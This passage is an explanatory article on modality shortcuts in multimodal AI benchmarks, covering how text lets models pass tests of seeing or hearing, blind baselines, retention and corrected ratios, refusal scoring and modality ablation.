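# Modality shortcuts: when text lets a model pass a test of seeing or hearing

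## What a perception test measures and when text is a shortcut

A modality shortcut is a way for an AI model to get the right answer on a test of seeing or hearing without using the picture, video or sound in question. The shortcut usually relies on text. The wording may leave only one sensible answer, the answer may be common knowledge, or the test may include a transcript. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect either good perception or good reading.

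The difficulty starts with how developers build these systems. A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text plus images, video or sound. Most start from a large language model, a network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then attach an encoder, a second network that turns pictures or recordings into vectors (lists of numbers). In the audio-visual models that *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) examines, a vision encoder cuts an image into small patches and produces a vector for each. An audio encoder does the same to a spectrogram, a chart of which pitches sound at each moment. Small adapter modules convert these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, so that image patches, slices of sound and written text end up in one sequence. The encoder and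 language model are less distinct in some newer designs. In Gemma 4, according to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), the main network processes audio frames itself.

In the usual design, the part of the model that writes the answer could already handle text before developers connected it to images or audio. It will produce a fluent answer whether or not the image or recording contributed anything.

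### One test item, taken apart

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a model can see or hear. For example, a video benchmark might include a twenty-second clip in which a guest hands over a present and the host unwraps it and says, "Oh, wonderful. Another vase." The model must choose whether the host feels delighted, annoyed, puzzled or frightened about the present.

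The clip's pictures and sound are the perceptual input, which the item is supposed to require. The question and the four options are text. The item may also come with a subtitle file that includes the host's line. Subtitles, transcripts and captions of this kind are a different sort of text, called content-bearing text, because they put part of the clip's content into words.

Each part of a test item can carry information on its own, even parts that seem incidental. To measure this, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful* (2026) gives a model every item in four forms: complete, without the image, without the question, and with only the options. Someone who sees only the options "delighted, annoyed, puzzled, frightened" can still reason that "frightened" is probably filler. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average (the chance level), so any clue that helps rule out a filler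 option raises the expected score above that.

Subtitles give a model the words of the soundtrack without using its audio encoder. *OmniEval* (2025) runs a video test three ways, as silent video, video with subtitles and video with sound. The last two both include the video host's words, but only the version with sound includes the host's voice.

### The definition, and the claim it depends on

Psychologists call the attribute a test is meant to measure the test's construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores, not of the test itself. The same questions can support one conclusion about a test-taker and fail to support another. Messick also described the fault that matters here, construct-irrelevant easiness, in which stray clues in an item let some people answer correctly in ways unrelated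 to the construct and so score too high.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, define a non-visual shortcut as "any pattern, regardless of origin, that renders visual input redundant" in a task designed to measure visual understanding. The same idea applies to sound and video. A modality shortcut is a way to get the right answer more often than chance without using the perceptual input that the score is supposed to show the model used. Whether something counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the score is claimed to show, usually by whoever reports it.

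Whether the subtitle in the vase clip is a shortcut depends on what the developer claims the test measures. Suppose the test is meant to show that a model can follow a film's plot, and the question is what the guest brought. It is fine for the model to get the answer from the subtitle, because dialogue is part of the plot and the claim doesn't specify how the model must receive it. But if the developer claims that the model can hear tone of voice, and asks how the host feels, the same subtitle is a shortcut, because a reader who notices the word "another" can pick "annoyed" without any sound. The subtitle also becomes a problem in the plot test if the developer reports the score as evidence of "video understanding", since that phrase suggests the model watched something.

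A designer who does want to test tone can choose clips in which the words mislead. *Words Speak Louder* (2026) describes a collection of sarcasm, polite refusals and ironic reports that keeps a clip only if most of a panel of text-only models misread its transcript. If the host had said "Oh, a vase, how lovely" in a flat voice, someone reading only the transcript would have chosen "delighted" and been wrong.

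School examiners apply the same reasoning when they decide what help to allow. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US test, pupils may have the computer read the mathematics questions aloud, but not the reading questions. The Maine Department of Education's *Maine NAEP 2026 Inclusion Policy for Students with Disabilities (SD)* (2025) gives the reason that the reading test is "an assessment of reading comprehension and not listening comprehension". British exam boards make a similar distinction. Under the rules of their joint council, JCQ (2025), a fine art candidate who cannot use her hands may not have someone else paint at her instruction, because painting is one of the skills the exam assesses. That objection does not apply to a helper who turns the pages of an exam paper.

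Constructs can be fuzzy, and Messick conceded that people will argue over what counts as irrelevant. General knowledge is especially hard to classify. Someone who estimates a refrigerator's height from a video combines what the footage shows with what they know about refrigerators, which is a legitimate and normal part of seeing. The knowledge becomes a shortcut when it is enough to give the same answer without the footage.

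There is also a difference between an item that offers a shortcut and a model that takes it. Brown and colleagues' definition concerns the item. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) instead gives a condition on the model. Every question Q has a designated modality d(Q), the input on which the answer ought to rest, and a model uses it properly when its answers A depend on that input alone out of all the inputs M it receives:

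$$p(A \mid Q, M) = p(A \mid Q, M_{d(Q)})$$

A test item can contain a text shortcut even if a particular model answers it from the picture. *EvaOmni* (2026) warns that even when several models consistently answer a question correctly from text alone, this does not by itself show that the question is flawed or that the models exploit a shortcut. For some questions, the likely answer is also the correct one.

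### Three routes around the input

The simplest shortcut is general knowledge. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer without the video because most refrigerators are about the same height. A question about an unusually small refrigerator would be a better test of seeing, because general knowledge would give the wrong answer.

A model can also answer without the image by using clues in the wording or the options. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, describe questions whose phrasing or options make only one answer plausible regardless of the image. An invented example is "What is the man using to keep off the rain?", with the options umbrella, violin, ladder and sandwich. Other clues appear only across the test as a whole. If most of a benchmark's counting questions have the answer 2, a model that has learned this pattern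 will do well by answering 2. Brown and colleagues call such regularities statistical shortcuts, to separate them from knowledge-based ones. The distinction is useful because world knowledge comes with the model from its training, whereas the overused 2 is a flaw that the test's designers introduced and can remove.

Text can also carry the content itself, as with the vase. General knowledge and clumsy wording give a model good odds of guessing correctly, but a subtitle states what the person in the clip said. Some systems use subtitles by design. *SleuthVLM* (2026) describes one that reads a video benchmark's official subtitles as a timed transcript. This is a sensible way to build a useful product, and it is a problem only when someone reads the resulting score as a measure of hearing.

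A model's text prior is what it can do with only the question, the options and general knowledge. Content-bearing text is not part of the text prior because it depends on the clip, even though the model receives it as ordinary text.

### Neighbouring problems

The term "modality shortcut" describes how a model reached a correct answer, while "hallucination" and "mirage" describe what its output contains. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as filling in ungrounded details within an otherwise valid frame, such as an invented citation in a real essay, and mirage as confidently describing an image that nobody supplied. A model that watches a clip and calls a green vase blue has hallucinated, but it hasn't taken a shortcut. Picking the correct answer "annoyed" from the subtitle is a shortcut, even though the output contains nothing false. A shortcut can also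 accompany an invented description, as when a model with no X-ray describes one in detail and picks the right diagnosis from the patient's history.

Leaked test answers are harder to separate from text shortcuts. Benchmarks sit on the public internet, so their questions and answer keys sometimes end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Messick gave human examples of this, such as a reading passage that some pupils already know well or a sight-reading exercise that a musician has already practised. A leaked answer bypasses the picture, and Brown and colleagues' phrase "regardless of origin", read literally, would cover it. But leaks and shortcuts need different remedies. A leak can spoil a flawless item, and writing a new item solves the problem until that one leaks too. A shortcut in the wording will reappear in every new item that follows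 the same template, even if no model has seen one before. Both raise the blind baseline, the score a model gets with the perceptual input withheld, so that score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Some shortcuts lie inside the image. A model that labels any animal standing on grass a cow has used the picture, but the wrong part of it. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) covers a less obvious example, in tests of whether models notice that a question has no answer. In one of these tests, masking the table images left visual traces that gave away which questions were unanswerable. Test-makers should worry about such flaws, but they concern which visual evidence the model used, whereas with a text shortcut it is unclear whether the model used any. In tests of hearing, the picture itself can be the shortcut. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* covers this problem, in which a cello on the screen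 can lead a model to report that it hears one.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model sees a photo of a street corner, reads "Rue de Rivoli" on a sign and answers "Paris". If the test is meant to show that the model can extract information from photographs, the sign is not a modality shortcut, because its letters exist only as pixels and withholding the photo removes them too. If the test is meant to show that the model recognises cities by their architecture, the sign does spoil the item, just as a grassy background can spoil a test of recognising cows. If other software reads the sign first and pastes the words into the prompt, the text becomes a modality shortcut, because the model can answer without the picture. Designers can separate written evidence from other visual evidence. *ScreenASR-Bench* (2026), a test of how speech recognition systems use what is on the screen, distinguishes on-screen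 text from indirect visual evidence.

**Subtitles burned into the frames.** Many videos carry their subtitles as part of the image, so deleting the subtitle file and muting the sound does not remove the words. In a test of hearing, reading these subtitles is a modality shortcut, even though the text comes through the vision encoder. The video system in *HIMMEL* (2026) has no dedicated audio encoder, yet it can list the subtitles of a television episode from the frames alone. In a test of watching, a model that reads the subtitles and ignores the actors is not strictly taking a modality shortcut, because it has used the visual input. This is better described as a shortcut inside the image, and covering the subtitles would help test whether the model follows the action.

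Someone who has never seen a painting can use a guidebook to correctly answer questions about who commissioned it, what the dog in the corner stands for and what colour the cloak is. The answers are excellent evidence that the person knows about the painting but no evidence that they have seen it. This is true even of the cloak's colour, because the guidebook is content-bearing text that records what someone else saw. Teachers face the same problem in open-book exams, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) draws a lesson from them for test design, which is to ask for something the book does not contain. For the painting, that might be whether the varnish has cracked across the dog's face. The paper adds that once a test allows a tool, its makers have to check what the tool can do alone on every item. This advice also applies well to subtitles.

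If a test measures how well someone follows a film's plot, a deaf person who answers every question by reading a perfect transcript of the dialogue has not taken a shortcut. Examiners take the same view. Smarter Balanced's *Usability, Accessibility, and Accommodations Guidelines* (2026), which govern a set of US school tests, permit closed captions on listening passages for pupils with a documented need and treat the resulting scores as valid. "Listening" here evidently means understanding language, usually by ear. JCQ makes a related allowance in foreign-language listening exams, where a live speaker may read out the transcript so that a candidate can lip-read.

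Exam bodies do not always agree on what a reading test should measure. Smarter Balanced lets a very small number of pupils use text-to-speech for reading passages and counts their scores as valid, while the National Assessment does not allow it. JCQ does not allow a human reader in the reading section of the English language exam but does allow a computer reader. Each body has had to decide whether "reading" includes decoding print. Benchmark designers often label a test "audio understanding" without making the same kind of decision about what the label covers.

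"Shortcut" here means that a score doesn't support the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, and the deaf reader has done nothing wrong by relying on captions. Her answers about the plot show that she understood the film, but they are no evidence that she heard it. On a question about the host's tone, she has only the words to go on. If the captioner heard the sarcasm and put "sarcastically" in brackets before the line, she will get that question right too, without having heard the tone herself.

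## Blind baselines: scoring a model without the image, video or sound

Researchers measure a blind baseline by removing the image, video or sound and asking the model the same questions again. If the blind score is close to the original score, the test has many shortcuts that the model can use. If the blind score is near chance, the test has few such shortcuts, or something went wrong with the run.

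A blind baseline needs no new data, but it is hard to run fairly and its result is hard to interpret. Small choices, such as how to count a refusal, can change the result by tens of points.

### Where the check comes from

Researchers have tested models on the question alone for about as long as there have been large datasets of questions about photographs. Brown and colleagues trace these question-only baselines to the 2015 paper *VQA* (visual question answering) by Antol and colleagues, which reported how well models did with only the question. In 2016, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten found that on Visual7W, a multiple-choice test, models given only the question and the candidate answers could compete with models that also had the image.

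Dataset builders responded by changing the data. For VQA v2 (2017), Goyal and colleagues paired questions with complementary images that lead to different answers. "Is the umbrella open?" might come with one photo of an open umbrella and one of a closed one, so a model that ignores the photos gives the same answer twice and gets one wrong. For VQA-CP (2018), Agrawal and colleagues instead redistributed the existing questions so that the common answers in the training set differ from those in the test set. If most bananas are yellow in training and green in the test, a model that has learned to answer "yellow" whenever a question mentions a banana will do badly.

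The same flaw turned up in text-only tests. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it undecided. For SNLI, the first large English dataset for this task, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict the label. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues, and separately Poliak and colleagues, showed that it often was, because the workers' writing habits revealed the labels to a classifier. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) report in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that one of Poliak's hypothesis-only classifiers beat always choosing the most common label by 35 points.

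Those researchers trained a classifier on the partial input. Most current blind baselines instead prompt an existing model without training it. Brown and colleagues point out that this shows what the model already answers blind, but can miss patterns it would learn from similar questions.

### Comparing the two scores

Let $a_{\text{full}}$ be a model's accuracy on the complete test, $a_{\text{blind}}$ its accuracy without the perceptual input, and $c$ the chance level. The input gain, $a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{blind}}$, is the number of points the input adds. The retention ratio, $a_{\text{blind}} / a_{\text{full}}$, is the share of the full score that remains without the input.

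$$\text{input gain} = a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{blind}} \qquad\qquad \text{retention ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}}}{a_{\text{full}}}$$

Brown and colleagues call the input gain the vision-blind gap. Asadi and colleagues call the retention ratio the "mirage score", and Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it the "text-prior rate" in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*.

The retention ratio gives a model credit for lucky guesses. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, therefore subtract chance from both scores before dividing:

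$$\text{corrected ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{full}} - c}$$

The correction can reverse a comparison. Suppose a model takes two tests about photographs of birds. One asks whether the bird is flying, and the other asks which of ten species it is.

| | Is it flying? (yes or no) | Which species? (ten options) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% | 10% |
| Full score | 70% | 70% |
| Blind score | 55% | 49% |
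| Input gain | 15 points | 21 points |
| Retention ratio | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Corrected ratio | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The species test has a bigger problem with text shortcuts than the flying test, even though the flying test has the higher retention ratio. Nearly all of the flying test's blind score can be explained by random guessing. On the species test, guessing among ten species would be right about 10% of the time, so a model that is right half the time without a photo is getting a lot of help from the text.

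We can interpret the corrected ratio by assuming that a model always gets a share $k$ of the questions right and guesses uniformly at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)c$, so $k = (a-c)/(1-c)$. Dividing the blind $k$ by the full $k$ cancels the $1-c$ and leaves the corrected ratio. Under this assumption, $k$ on the flying test is 40% with the photos and 10% without them. On the species test, it is 67% with the photos and 43% without them.

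Ye and colleagues found the same effect in real benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, the plain ratio is 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. After correction, the ratios fall to 0.27 and 0.66.

Chance also props up some published claims. Asadi and colleagues report that in every pairing of model and benchmark they tried, the blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy that images added. That is the same as saying that every retention ratio was above one half. One of their benchmarks, the radiology test VQA-Rad, consists of 430 yes/no questions, and a model that tosses a coin on such questions keeps at least half of any full score it could have had. For that benchmark the finding was nearly guaranteed. (It was not guaranteed for the others, which have more options.)

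The corrected ratio is unstable when the full score is barely above chance, because the denominator is tiny. On a four-option test, scores of 27% with images and 26% without give a ratio of 0.5, but a full score one point higher would give 0.33, and one point lower would give 1. The ratio is also negative if the blind score falls below chance. The chance score $c$ usually assumes that a guesser picks evenly among the options, but a model can score higher by always giving the most common answer. Ye and colleagues set $c$ to zero for free-form answers, though a model can still guess right about half the time when the question needs a yes or a no.

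### Lucky guesses

Test designers often want a list of the questions that can be answered from text alone, so that they can rewrite or delete them. A single blind run is a poor way to make this list, because the model also gets some questions right by guessing. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 300 of which can be answered from the text. A blind model that gets those 300 right and guesses evenly among the options on the other 700 will, on average, get 175 more right and score 475. Counting all 475 as answerable from text overstates the number by more than half, and 37% of the listed questions would be there by luck.

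Some researchers treat a blind score as the share of questions a model can answer from text, though it also includes lucky guesses. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Watch Before You Answer* that models can answer 40–60% of the questions in popular video benchmarks from text alone. Their evidence includes GPT-5's text-only score of 48.2% on Video-MME, a four-option test about videos. If GPT-5 either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, it knew about 31% of the answers. That is a smaller flaw, but still a serious one for a video test.

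Running the blind test several times reduces the number of questions wrongly marked as answerable if the marking rule is strict, but increases it if the rule is loose. The table gives the share of four-option questions unanswerable from the text alone that each rule would wrongly mark as answerable, assuming independent guesses.

| Blind runs | Count it if right every time | Count it if right at least once |
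|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 68% |
| 10 | about 0% | 94% |

If a model gets a text-answerable question right nine times out of ten, it will be right three times in a row only 73% of the time, so a designer who uses the strict rule will miss about a quarter of these questions. The loose rule suits a designer who wants to be sure that the remaining questions need the image and who doesn't mind throwing away good questions, but it is a bad way to estimate how many questions can be answered from text alone. Zhang and colleagues report that a model got 74.5% of the video questions in a large training set right at least once in ten blind attempts, but random guessing would achieve 94% on four-option questions. The same model got only 7.1% right all ten times.

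Pooling different models can also remove too many questions. Asadi and colleagues' cleaning procedure deletes every question that at least one of three models gets right blind. Under this rule, three models guessing independently would delete 58% of the four-option questions whose text gives no clue to the answer.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) shows how much a blind score can depend on whether a model must pass a task once or every time. It removed the media from all 522 tasks of a visual reasoning test and ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three times, keeping the prompt, marking criteria and judge the same. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, nine or ten of those 67 tasks would have been passed all three times, so even the four may be luck. One task asks from which side of a player the puck passed. The blind model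 got this right at least once, while the same model with the footage got it wrong all three times.

Repeated runs only help if the model's guesses vary. Many evaluators set models to always take the most probable next word, so ten runs give much the same answer. Rotating the answer options partly solves this. A model that always picks the letter B will be right in only one of a question's four rotations, so a rule that requires the right answer in every rotation leaves that question off the list. *Moment-Video* (2026), a test about brief events in videos, applies this rule to multiple-choice questions in its text-only runs, using every option order that the evaluators try.

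Rotating the answer options controls for a model's preference for certain letters, but not for certain answers. A blind model might consistently guess that the man in the photo is a plumber rather than a baker, florist or judge, and choose "plumber" wherever it appears. If such guesses are arbitrary, about a quarter will be right, and they will stay right through every rotation. Zhang and colleagues found 97% agreement when they rotated the options for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the questions they had selected. They reasonably conclude that their selection doesn't depend on option position, but the result doesn't show that every blind success reflects a real clue. Only the overall score can show how many guesses were right by chance, since a model guessing arbitrarily scores about 25%.

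### What replaces the missing input

Some models will not run without an image, so omitting it is not always possible in a blind test. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on the same questions, had to use two methods. Models that accept text alone received only the question and options, and the rest received a uniform mid-grey image of the original size. Blind scores can be safely compared across these models only if the two methods give similar results, and they often don't.

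*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) ran the same task, on possessive words, with no image, with an empty image and with an unrelated image.

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
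| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |

GPT-4o and Gemma-3 score nearly as well with an empty image as with no image. Ovis2-8B falls from 48% with no image to zero with an empty one, probably because it stopped giving usable answers. An unrelated image gives the model misleading evidence, so a model that uses images can score lower with it than with no image, as GPT-4o does. The score then reflects both the loss of the right image and the effect of the wrong one.

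Small differences between blind scores also matter more when the scores are converted to ratios. On the geometry problems in Geometry3K, the Qwen model that Ye and colleagues studied scored 17.5% with the figures, 9.0% with a grey canvas and 6.8% with no image. The two blind scores are about two points apart, but the retention ratio (the blind score divided by the score with figures) is 0.51 with the canvas and 0.39 with no image.

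The usual placeholder for sound is silence, but silence can change a model's answers. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, added irrelevant audio to questions that models could answer from text alone. With five seconds of silence, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems stayed at 79.15%, but 10% of its answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Phi-4-Multimodal lost about two and a half points on science questions, and 16% of its answers flipped. Both models always took the most probable next word, so random sampling does not explain the flips. Longer silences did more damage. Silence is often adequate for measuring overall accuracy, but not for listing which questions can be answered from text, since one entry in ten may change with the placeholder. Foo and colleagues leave the audio out altogether for this reason.

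An evaluator can either blind the multimodal model itself or test its text-only backbone, the language model that developers started from. Testing a backbone that never trained on images or sound shows how much of the test can be answered by reading and general knowledge. It can't show how much of the multimodal model's score might come from text, because later training also changes how the model handles text. Foo and colleagues test both and find that most audio models, without audio, beat their own backbones. Some of that gain could come from training on questions in the benchmark's style. Both scores in a retention ratio should come from the same model, preferably with the same settings. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes sent it into endless loops. They found no significant difference between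 the two settings on the datasets where they checked.

### Refusals and the Video-MME score

When asked about a missing picture, a well-behaved model might say that the picture is missing. Its blind score can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts such refusals. For example, a blind model might answer 40 of 100 four-option questions, get 20 right, and decline the other 60. If refusals count as wrong, its score is 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. If each refusal earns a quarter-point, the average for a random guess, the score is 35%. If the evaluator excludes refusals, it is 50%.

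The effect is usually smaller because most models rarely decline to answer. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models answered 1,116 science questions without the images, and the models said that necessary image evidence was missing in only 9.2% of responses. Overall blind accuracy was 21.0%. If all those responses counted as wrong, dropping them would raise it to 23.2%. In another example, Brown and colleagues gave chance credit to the many answers from a text-only model on the vision benchmark CV-Bench that did not name an option. Training on the test's text raised the model's score by 13.1 points, and scoring those answers as wrong would have increased the gain to 18.4 points.

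Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) wanted the questions in *Video-MME* to be impossible to answer without the video. They reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% in a question-only run. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reran Gemini 1.5 Pro on the questions and options alone and got 41.4%.

The original figure is odd because it is well below chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to refusals. Their default prompt asked for the most likely answer based on knowledge and common sense, and earlier Gemini models, including 1.5 Pro, often declined to answer. A stronger prompt, which said that the video and subtitles were unavailable and ended "Do not refuse to answer", produced the 41.4%. They say outright in one place that refusals caused the low score, but in another that the discrepancy "likely" stems from sensitivity to prompts. If Gemini would have been right 41.4% of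 the time whenever it answered, it must have declined about 64% of the questions to score under 15%. That rate is high but not implausible for a cautious model.

Fu and colleagues' filtering may also have lowered the score. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a filter, sending questions it could answer from text back to their writers for revision. The same model will tend to score low after such a filter, since the questions it got right were sent back. If its guesses are consistent, it can even score below chance without refusing any questions. But the filter can't fully explain the low score, because the rerun used the surviving questions and still came out well above chance. Refusals would explain both results, since a model that often declines to answer during filtering will let through many questions it could have guessed.

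It is also unclear whether the "question-only" run included the four answer options, because Fu and colleagues say only that they gave the model the textual questions. Zhang and colleagues' prompts list all four. Without options, a score under 15% would be unremarkable, and a later run with options would be expected to do better. Refusals are still the best-supported cause, and probably the main one. Rerunning the original prompt and counting the refusals would settle the question.

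Either way, the two blind scores give very different ratios. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0% on Video-MME with video frames and no subtitles. With the original blind score, its retention ratio is below 0.20 and its corrected ratio is below −0.20, which makes no sense as a share. With the rerun, the ratios are 0.55 and 0.33.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

The prompt that got Gemini to answer told it that the video was unavailable. Evaluators disagree about whether to tell the model that the input is missing. In what Asadi and colleagues call mirage mode, the model gets the question without the image and isn't told that the image is missing. In guess mode, the model is told that the image is missing and asked for its best guess.

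They compared mirage mode and guess mode for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three. On MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23 subject categories, guess mode did better in 5, and 2 were tied. If each of the 28 untied categories were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries, so noise is a poor explanation.

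Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two regimes. When it responds as if an image were present, it can exploit hidden patterns in a benchmark, such as traces of how the question writers worked, which a person reading the questions would not notice. When told that the image is missing, it reasons deliberately from the text instead and loses access to those patterns. Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which gives the idea some support because models seem to have learned something about particular datasets. That doesn't establish a switch between regimes, and the team says that its account of the mechanism is inferential.

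Greater caution could produce the same drop. A model told that the image is missing may choose the vaguest or most harmless option, or refuse to answer, which lowers the score if refusals count as wrong. In medicine, a bias towards disease might also contribute. Asadi and colleagues found that when a model invents a scan, it leans towards disease. Exam questions often have a disease as the answer, so an invented tumour may lead to the right option more often than a sensible reluctance to diagnose would, even if the questions contain no hidden pattern.

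The prompts also differ in more than one way. The guess-mode prompt told GPT-5.1 to write its reason for the chosen answer. It also came after each benchmark's standard instructions, which still told the model to use the image, so the model was told both that the image was missing and to answer from it. A cleaner experiment would add only the sentence about the missing image, count the refusals and repeat the comparison on new questions by different authors. The gap should shrink on the new questions if hidden patterns in the old benchmarks caused it, and remain if caution did.

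Later work has not settled what causes mirage answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) proposes two sources, spurious internal images and biases in the text. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), *Mirage Probes* presents these as a hypothesis, and its evidence is correlational.

Mentioning the missing input lowered GPT-5.1's score, but a prompt that mentioned it and forbade refusals seems to have raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score a great deal. No single wording is neutral for all models. Since a blind baseline is meant to show how well a model can do from text alone, it makes sense to run the test both with and without mentioning the missing input and report the higher score. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of many video benchmarks, similarly measures against the stronger of two blind models. However, its prompt tells both models that they will not see the video, so if they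 behave like GPT-5.1, the audit understates their text-only performance.

### When text and image both suffice

A correct blind answer shows only that the model didn't need the image. The model may still have used the image when it had one, because the text and the image can each be enough on their own. A person with the photo for the earlier umbrella question could get the same answer from the wording or from the picture.

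Even careful researchers can wrongly conclude that a model ignores an image because its answers barely change without it. Asadi and colleagues write that systems whose outputs barely change without the image are "by definition, not grounding their reasoning in that input". That is fair for a model whose answers never change over a wide range of questions, including some where the text points to the wrong answer. But on a question whose text gives away the answer, or a benchmark full of such questions, the outputs would barely change even if the model examined the image closely. *Mirage Probes* labels a response to an image as mirage-like when it closely resembles the response without the image, but acknowledges that this is only a proxy, because the output alone can't show whether the model relied on the image.

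Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on geometry problems, rewarding correct answers and withholding every figure. The model could earn its rewards from text alone, but it still used the figures when tested with them. It gained 13.7 points over its starting score with the figures and only 4.4 without them.

A wrong blind answer also doesn't prove that a question needs the image. On a four-option question, a model that guesses both times will be right with the image and wrong without it in $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac34$, or 19%, of cases. Foo and colleagues use the category "Audio-Needed" for items that a model gets right with the audio and wrong without it. They also count the items with the opposite result. Pure guessing would make the two groups about equally large, so the size of the second group gives a rough estimate of how many items are in the first by luck.

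An experimenter who wants to know whether a model uses an input it could do without has to change that input and check whether the answer changes to match. Srikanth and Rudinger did this for natural language inference. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a language model, on full pairs of premise and hypothesis, and another on the hypotheses alone. The hypothesis-only model scored 70% on SNLI and the full model 91%, a retention ratio of 0.77, which could suggest that the full model relied mostly on the hypotheses. They then picked examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the premises so that a different label became correct. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox in a lush green field, and in the new one she is riding it in the Sahara.

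A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of the rewritten examples wrong. The complete model got about three quarters of the 600 examples right, across SNLI and a related dataset. It did worst, at 42%, on SNLI examples whose label changed from "neutral" to "entailment", so the hypothesis probably still influenced its answers. But the model was clearly using the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring part of its input, but does not prove that it is.

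Their evidence comes from one small model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test with more tasks, datasets and setups, including models that learned from examples in the prompt, and found more mixed results. Some models trained on complete inputs did rely on the partial-input patterns, depending on the task and the data.

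## Modality ablation: which input a correct answer depends on

A blind baseline removes the image, video or sound and keeps the text. Modality ablation removes or replaces each input in turn, including the text, and compares the results. Both can reveal a text shortcut, but ablation can also show that a model can answer from the image alone, without the question, or that it needs both.

### Four conditions

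*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful* presents each item in four forms: the full item, the question and options, the image and options, and the options alone. Every form keeps the options so that the model has something to choose from. We write the accuracies on these forms as $a_{\text{full}}$, $a_{\text{text}}$, $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{options}}$, respectively. Each comparison between them isolates a different effect.

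| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $a_{\text{options}}$ − chance | Clues in the options themselves |
| $a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{options}}$ | What the question adds when there is no image |
| $a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{text}}$ | What the image adds once the model has the question (the input gain) |
| $a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{image}}$ | What the question adds once the model has the image |

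The value of one input can depend on whether the other is there. The interaction captures this:

$$a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{image}} + a_{\text{options}}$$

The interaction is positive when the image and question together help more than the sum of their separate contributions, and negative when those contributions overlap. An average over a whole benchmark can hide both effects. If half the questions need both inputs and the other half can be answered from either one alone, the positive and negative interactions may cancel out, so it is better to classify questions one at a time.

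### One question through the grid

SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, has a question about the colour of the chair next to the blue couch. The photo shows a room with a blue couch, a purple chair and some yellow furnishings, and the options are colours. Someone with only the options has to guess. Adding the question tells them which chair to look for but not what colour it is. With the photo and options but no question, they can see several of the colours but don't know which object to look at. They need both the photo and the question to answer reliably.

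Other SEED-Bench questions give different results. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful* classified them by giving people the answer options with either the question or the image.

| What the question asks | Question and options | Image and options | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the chair next to the blue couch | Not enough | Not enough | Needs both |
| Colour of the sidewalk | Enough | Not enough | Text-sufficient |
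| What shoes the man is wearing | Not enough | Enough | Image-sufficient |
| Which object has a green blanket on its back | Enough | Enough | Redundant |

Most people would guess that a sidewalk is gray. The shoe question can be answered without its wording because the options are all footwear and the photo shows a man in black leather boots.

The blanket question is redundant because either the text or the photo is enough to answer it. Its options are bicycle, car, horse and building, and only a horse has a back that anyone would put a blanket on. Someone who saw the photo and the options but not the question would also choose the horse, because mounted horses fill the picture. Neither way of answering requires noticing the green blanket. Redundant questions therefore have a text shortcut in a test of seeing, just as text-sufficient ones do, even though a model could also answer them by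 looking.

### Removing the question

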